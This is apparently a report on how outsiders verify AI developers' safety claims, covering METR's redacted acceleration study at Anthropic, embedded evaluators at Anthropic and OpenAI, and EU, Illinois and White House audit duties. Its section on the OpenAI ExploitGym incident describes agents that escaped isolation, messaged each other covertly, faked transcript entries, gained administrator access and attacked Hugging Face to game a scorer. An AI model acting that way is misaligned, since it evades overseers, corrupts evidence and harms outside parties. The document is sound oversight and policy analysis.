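METR could find the discrepancy only because it had both versions. Comparing a company's internal and published writing takes fairly little effort, and it is one of the few parts of the assessment whose result outsiders can follow for themselves.

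### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. The public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms (how much more a company gets out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of these hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

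This rule was stricter than the one in the four-company review, where METR left many redactions unmarked. In November, METR stated that its table and in-text notes covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell where the argument has gaps and roughly how large they are.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, and inferred a significant risk of still faster acceleration. This is probably the most alarming finding in the assessment and one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks and METR said its own understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An economist who expects a shortage of chips for experiments to slow Anthropic down would want to see how METR dealt with that possibility.

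METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public could not weigh this evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach its own view. METR concluded that the report did not achieve transparency of evidence, the standard Cotra had argued for earlier in the year, and that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

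Publishing a conclusion without the evidence has some value, because journalists and legislators can quote it and METR's reputation suffers if events prove it wrong. But people who disagree with the conclusion can't argue with it without the evidence, so they can only decide how far to trust METR.

### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish thought the company had made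 the right call but was still weighing the pros and cons. McCandlish shared many of METR's conclusions, and described this project as separate from the embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company as part of Anthropic's commitment to pacing the frontier.

The roadmap argument has some merit. To show that AI is causing the acceleration, METR would have to describe which parts of the research have sped up and how. Competitors would want the same information, and careful wording could not fully separate it from the evidence. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and McCandlish mentioned commercial sensitivity first.

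Critics objected to how much the public had to take on trust. Brinsa wrote that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Brinsa also worried about delay, because if models help build their successors, oversight would have to happen in the months between an internal advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. Mowshowitz also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

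The subpoena idea shows a weakness in McCandlish's defence. The danger that rivals will copy Anthropic's methods is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals and the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a second evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, who could repeat METR's analysis and publish only whether the conclusions held up. This may not be enough for a government outside the United States. A Chinese official would see an American nonprofit vouching for an American company, with the evidence withheld so that developers like China's could not use it.

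METR is less free than the critics to argue this point. It noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What readers can conclude

Public evidence best supports the claim that Anthropic's scores on its own index have been rising faster since October 2025. The size of the increase is much less certain, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to less clearly specified work, whose results are hard to grade. Anthropic also privately thought it might be past a factor of two when it told the public it was not.

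METR's central estimate is more credible because its team started out sceptical. The team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power. Most of them changed their minds after seeing the internal data, and METR disclosed the disagreement that remained. McCandlish also largely agreed with the findings, though he had every opportunity to dispute them. However, a company about to sell shares may not mind a reputation for fast progress, so its agreement on speed is weaker evidence than its agreement on the threshold would have been.

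Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the unpublished evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR warned that the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings. Readers can't confirm that AI caused most of the acceleration or that no bottleneck lies ahead. They also can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which METR called plausible for the July models. The answer depends on how the company's policy counts progress that AI did not cause.

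Anthropic could settle the last point by stating directly whether it has crossed the threshold and what definition it used. This would reveal no research methods, and it would give outsiders a way to check whether the precautions that the policy attaches to the threshold are in place. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. It is unclear whether Anthropic had done so by 5 December.

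## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic relied on records that the company collected and handed over. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, so they can look through its systems themselves and ask staff what a record means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this arrangement because some risks depend on how a company's live systems fit together, and a copy built for a remote evaluator may differ from those systems or soon go out of date. The paper also argues that on-site work can be safer for the company than remote access, because the evaluator uses a company laptop in a company office and nobody has to send login details for an unreleased model over the internet.

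Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests that summer. OpenAI had already let outsiders in to investigate the best-known of these incidents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and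 that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that flaws in the exercises made impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though as far as the researchers could tell, the check that the agents were trying to beat did not exist.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits gave them much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that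 had used the main message board.

The researchers then checked the board against the transcripts by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but to hide a large group of agents it would have had to alter both consistently.

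In this case the agents, as well as the company, could have altered the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

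The outside researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody from outside could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse. The outside researchers also had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure instead of retrieving it themselves, although they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff.

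The agreed scope was limited to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The report therefore describes that period in detail but contains very little about whether it was typical.

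Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them very long, in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, according to Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

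About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers were relying on a model to describe misconduct in which copies of it had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught one. They did notice that the analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and in one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's action was malicious. A model from another developer might have avoided some of this, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

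OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some editorial decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents.

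Separate pilot reviews in 2026 also found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. METR reported the findings for Anthropic, and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* described those for OpenAI.

### What the two companies offered

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on.

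Anthropic announced its three-tier programme on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of a risk report on these terms. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Third-tier evaluators also get access close to an employee's. So far only METR has this access, with a team of six.

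OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives four organisations separate assignments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's descriptions of them:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will place six people at OpenAI. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
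- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests of a model's behaviour after training are good enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
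- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

The terms differ between the companies, and at OpenAI also between the organisations. Apollo has published the most detail about its own.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR's team has company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | Each organisation gets material for its own assignment. Apollo may examine agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. |
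| Staff interviews | Staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. | Apollo may speak with employees whom OpenAI has selected, and can suggest others. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for its contacts. |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase. |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact only narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions. |
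| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. First-tier evaluators need its approval. | Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |
| Payment | METR takes no payment for assessments but accepts free use of models. | The same policy applies to METR. |

Anthropic's redaction rule is the better of the two as written, but its value depends on how the company interprets the categories of information it may redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among them. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, Amodei's original proposal also let the company remove commercially sensitive information. That category could cover much of what an evaluator most wants to publish, as Anthropic's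 redactions to the separate acceleration report showed. Under the new terms, METR could at least object publicly.

The reports on OpenAI's programme by Mother Jones and the US public broadcaster NPR (in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) give no payment terms for the three organisations other than METR. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, because its assignment looks to Mowshowitz much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose client has tried to buy it is in an unusual position.

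### Seven questions about the design

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, wrote after the September pledges but before either programme began. They set out seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle in advance:

1. Which systems and practices will the evaluators examine?
2. How will they gather information?
3. How long will they stay?
4. When will they come?
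5. What terms will govern their access, security duties, independence and legal protection?
6. What will they publish?
7. Who will hear about serious findings?

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least three subjects: how the company monitors its own AI agents, what limits it puts on what those agents can reach, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices in general, which could cover all three. OpenAI's four assignments concentrate on models' behaviour and on monitoring. None is mainly about the limits on agents, even though the Hugging Face breach began when agents got past such limits. This gap is partly excusable, because Charnock and colleagues knew of no earlier trial of an assessment of these limits, and one would expose very sensitive details of a company's security.

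Evaluators can gather information by testing systems, questioning staff and reading internal documents. Charnock and colleagues want them to do all three so that they can check the documents against how the systems behave. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and granting additional requests unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Anthropic's terms come close to this. OpenAI offers "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it agrees with Apollo in advance on which models and questions the work covers. METR has more freedom, since it can choose what to look for in the training run and how, and can sample versions of the model saved during training.

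This last kind of access is valuable because a model may show a bad tendency halfway through training and then learn to hide it. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, whose explicit reasoning about whether it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would not know how that happened.

Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence because companies change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. Permanent evaluators can also investigate an incident immediately and check whether a fix has worked. Anthropic has promised a continuous presence. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long compared with the six days of the Hugging Face investigation, but a fixed end date can still discourage evaluators from pursuing a surprising lead late in their stay. For temporary visits, Charnock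 and colleagues suggest a regular schedule plus an extra review after any serious incident. A company that decides each time whether to invite evaluators can wait until it expects good results. Random unannounced visits would prevent this, but they are hard to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and a secure laptop.

The general terms should protect both sides. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and wait some time before taking a job with a company they have assessed or one of its rivals. This would address companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors and the public's fear that they will go easy on a future employer. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to promise in the contract not to sue evaluators for testing within the agreed scope.

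Publication terms have improved since the summer. The Straits Times reports that evaluators in the pilot at OpenAI gave the company 61 pages but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and couldn't independently disclose what the company had redacted. Both new programmes allow evaluators to discuss redactions. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, each followed by a public response from the company with a plan for each recommendation it accepts and a reason for each one it declines. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet that pace while the pilot lasts. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and limitations of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

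Charnock and colleagues propose that serious findings go first to a senior employee who must respond, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if the company does nothing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are suitable internal bodies. But neither CNA nor Boise State Public Radio mentions a right for evaluators to take findings to the committee or the trust. Without that right, if managers ignore a warning, the evaluator can only publish what the redaction rules allow.

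METR works with both companies, so it might eventually be able to report whether each keeps a promise they share, but the current terms of that work make this difficult. METR has a broad view of Anthropic and a close view of one training run at OpenAI, so a problem it found at only one company might well exist at both.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that none of the organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed out that OpenAI approves individual members of many of the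 teams, and that a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement called the METR assessment "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

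The critics are right about the wording. An OpenAI employee doesn't need permission to talk to each colleague, and Altman promised more than access to some of what researchers use. The November announcement cited the company's commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. Mowshowitz was still glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to choose four credible organisations and give them useful work.

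OpenAI's terms are less restrictive in some other respects. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and the results of training runs, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The main difference from Anthropic seems to be who decides what evaluators look at. This matters a great deal for verification because a company could hand over such material about one model and still steer evaluators away from another. A right to approve team members is less worrying, since governments have a similar right over the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites.

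### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's restrictions on talking to staff attracted more attention because the company had said a few weeks earlier, on 9 October 2026, that it had dismissed three safety researchers. It said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach.

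The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had attributed the firing to how Korbak communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni reported being accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

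In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full, OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. OpenAI has not described the breach, possibly for legal reasons, and the three researchers can only report what the company told them. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers shared something they considered part of their job but the company considered confidential. In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told the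 Wall Street Journal that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so in any case.

### Staff as a source of evidence

The dismissals matter for verification whichever account is true. Staff know things that nobody writes down, such as which test the team stopped trusting or which warning a manager ignored. They can also tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. After the dismissals, OpenAI employees had reason to think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, even if it seemed to be part of their job.

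A made-up example gives a sense of how much evidence this could cost. Suppose 20 employees know about a serious failing, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator with whom they can speak freely. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If the evaluator may speak with only three of the 20, the chance that at least one of them mentions the failing falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If fear also halves each person's likelihood of mentioning it, the chance falls to about 14%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which overstates the chance, because a well-publicised dismissal frightens everyone at once. If the company chooses the three, it could also pick people who have never heard of the failing.

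Apollo's terms also require its team to inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. This protects OpenAI against careless leaks, but it also prevents those employees from raising concerns about a manager in confidence. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would matter most to employees who disagree with the company.

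OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from its conversations with employees. Apollo may use an employee's statement only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule has some advantages, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a company takes a bigger risk by signing a false statement than an employee does by misremembering something in conversation. But the rule works best for facts that OpenAI is happy to confirm. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month, and the logs that would prove it are outside the agreed period. OpenAI would have to either attest to its own failing or decline. Readers could infer something from a refusal, but less if OpenAI often refuses for harmless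 reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

Evaluators may need protection too. Charnock and colleagues recommend protecting them from retaliation, by the developer or their own organisation, if they report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. Confidentiality agreements should make an exception for such reports, they say, though they concede that qualifying events are hard to define and that the exception may create legal risks for the developer. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has reason to worry about what evaluators write down, since a court may order them to hand over their notes.

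### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its programme with banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). One US regulator has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The comparison is apt in that both kinds of examiner get to know one institution well over a long period and can notice changes a visitor would miss.

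Some security specialists think the difference in scale makes the comparison with bank examiners misleading. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expected a small team with an employee's access to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents that access brings.

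METR's own record supports this concern. Its study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. At that rate, a team of six could run about two such studies at once. AI agents can help with the reading, but in the Hugging Face investigation they made many mistakes, and people needed a long time to check their work.

Small inspection teams can be effective in some industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, which is fewer than METR has at Anthropic. But those inspectors have the backing of a government agency and detailed rules to check against, while evaluators embedded in AI companies still have to develop many of their methods as they work. A reactor also changes far less from month to month than an AI company does.

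Examiners who stay at a company for a long time can become too friendly with the people they examine. Regulators deal with this by rotating staff and by making some senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. METR could have staff who don't work at Anthropic review the team's findings, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but rotation is harder because so few people have the necessary skills.

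The biggest difference is legal power. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and wrote many of the terms, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners. US law is stricter still for slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector present. If METR left Anthropic over a disputed redaction, Anthropic could keep training its next model without pausing.

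## Audit duties in the European Union, Illinois and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access voluntarily, and other developers can refuse. The European Union, Illinois and the White House have each tried to make outside checks an obligation. The EU has a code of practice, backed by a law with large fines, under which evaluators test models. Illinois has a law requiring a yearly audit of whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework. The White House has an accord, a public promise signed by the leaders of six companies, under which auditors check whether a company's controls work.

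### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office in another way that it complies with the Act.

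The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends it to the AI Office, and then assesses each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. When the model goes on sale, the signatory must send the AI Office a report with its test results and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

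Testing by the company alone is normally not enough. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant appendix, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

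Both exceptions are reasonable, because there are few qualified evaluators and many new models differ little from the last one. But the developer judges first whether an exception applies, and also sets the release date that evaluators have to work around. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

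The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the evaluators in METR's review or the embedded programmes had comparable powers. Appointing experts is particularly useful for verification because the company then doesn't choose the checker or the evidence.

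The AI Act requires officials and appointed experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because the code of practice calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may remove sensitive details from them. Governments outside the EU mostly have to rely on those summaries too.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. In the EU, the Act still applies to models from Meta and Chinese companies, but those companies have not made the code's promise to use outside evaluators. NPR's statement that EU law recommends but does not require such evaluators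 is right about the Act but incomplete for companies that signed the code.

### Illinois' yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state safety law for large AI developers, after those of California and New York, and the only one to require an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, so no company has yet had to undergo an audit under it.

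The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A start-up with little revenue could train an equally dangerous model without having to be audited. The definition does not exclude foreign companies, so a developer such as Alibaba could be covered if it trained a large enough model, although a state attorney general would find it hard to enforce an audit in Hangzhou.

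The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow one. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must describe any material deviation and the company's reason for it, explain the audit's methods, and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, which puts that person's reputation at stake.

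The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. This is a stronger position than METR had in early 2026, when a company could withdraw silently. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare documents written months apart.

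Within 30 days of getting the full report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends only the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access also get it "with redactions". The Act also exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in an investigation. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

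A developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on research speed might well have qualified as trade secrets under these rules, but the company would have had to give its reasons in the published document.

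A larger weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but it mostly requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" them. A precise framework exposes a company to more audit findings than a vague one, so the audit could encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks companies have published. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

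The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to Capitol News Illinois, late amendments clarified that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Other amendments, on auditors' qualifications and protecting proprietary information, responded to concerns from Anthropic and others.

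California and New York also require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. California allows 15 days for an incident report, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Akerman, a law firm, notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its framework. Outsiders can still compare the commitments in a published framework with events, and Illinois will also require an audit inside the company.

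### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments, are not among them.

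Each company made four commitments:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems.
2. It will give an internal team the job of ensuring that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
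4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth commitment fills a gap in the terms of the embedded programmes, which give evaluators no clear way to reach the board. Most of the accord's omissions concern the third commitment. The accord does not specify who chooses the auditor, what standard the auditor applies, or whether anyone outside the company reads the report. A narrow technical study might also satisfy this commitment, because the wording is "auditor or evaluator". According to ITPro, OpenAI counts the four assignments in its embedded programme towards its commitments under the accord, but nothing in the accord shows whether they are enough.

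The accord creates no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, criticized the accord, saying "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

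### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can enforce the accord even though the companies signed it voluntarily. A company that breaks a public commitment may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can act against deception without a new AI law.

The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the usual test, as set out in National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC has used this law for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, so the theory is not far-fetched.

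How well FTC enforcement works depends on which commitment a company breaks. If a signatory never hired an outside auditor, the FTC could show that fairly easily. The FTC would have a much harder time showing that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word and the company could produce an expert who thought they were. Materiality is also a problem. A hospital that buys an AI system might well care whether anyone audits the developer, but the FTC would have to argue that ordinary chatbot users care too.

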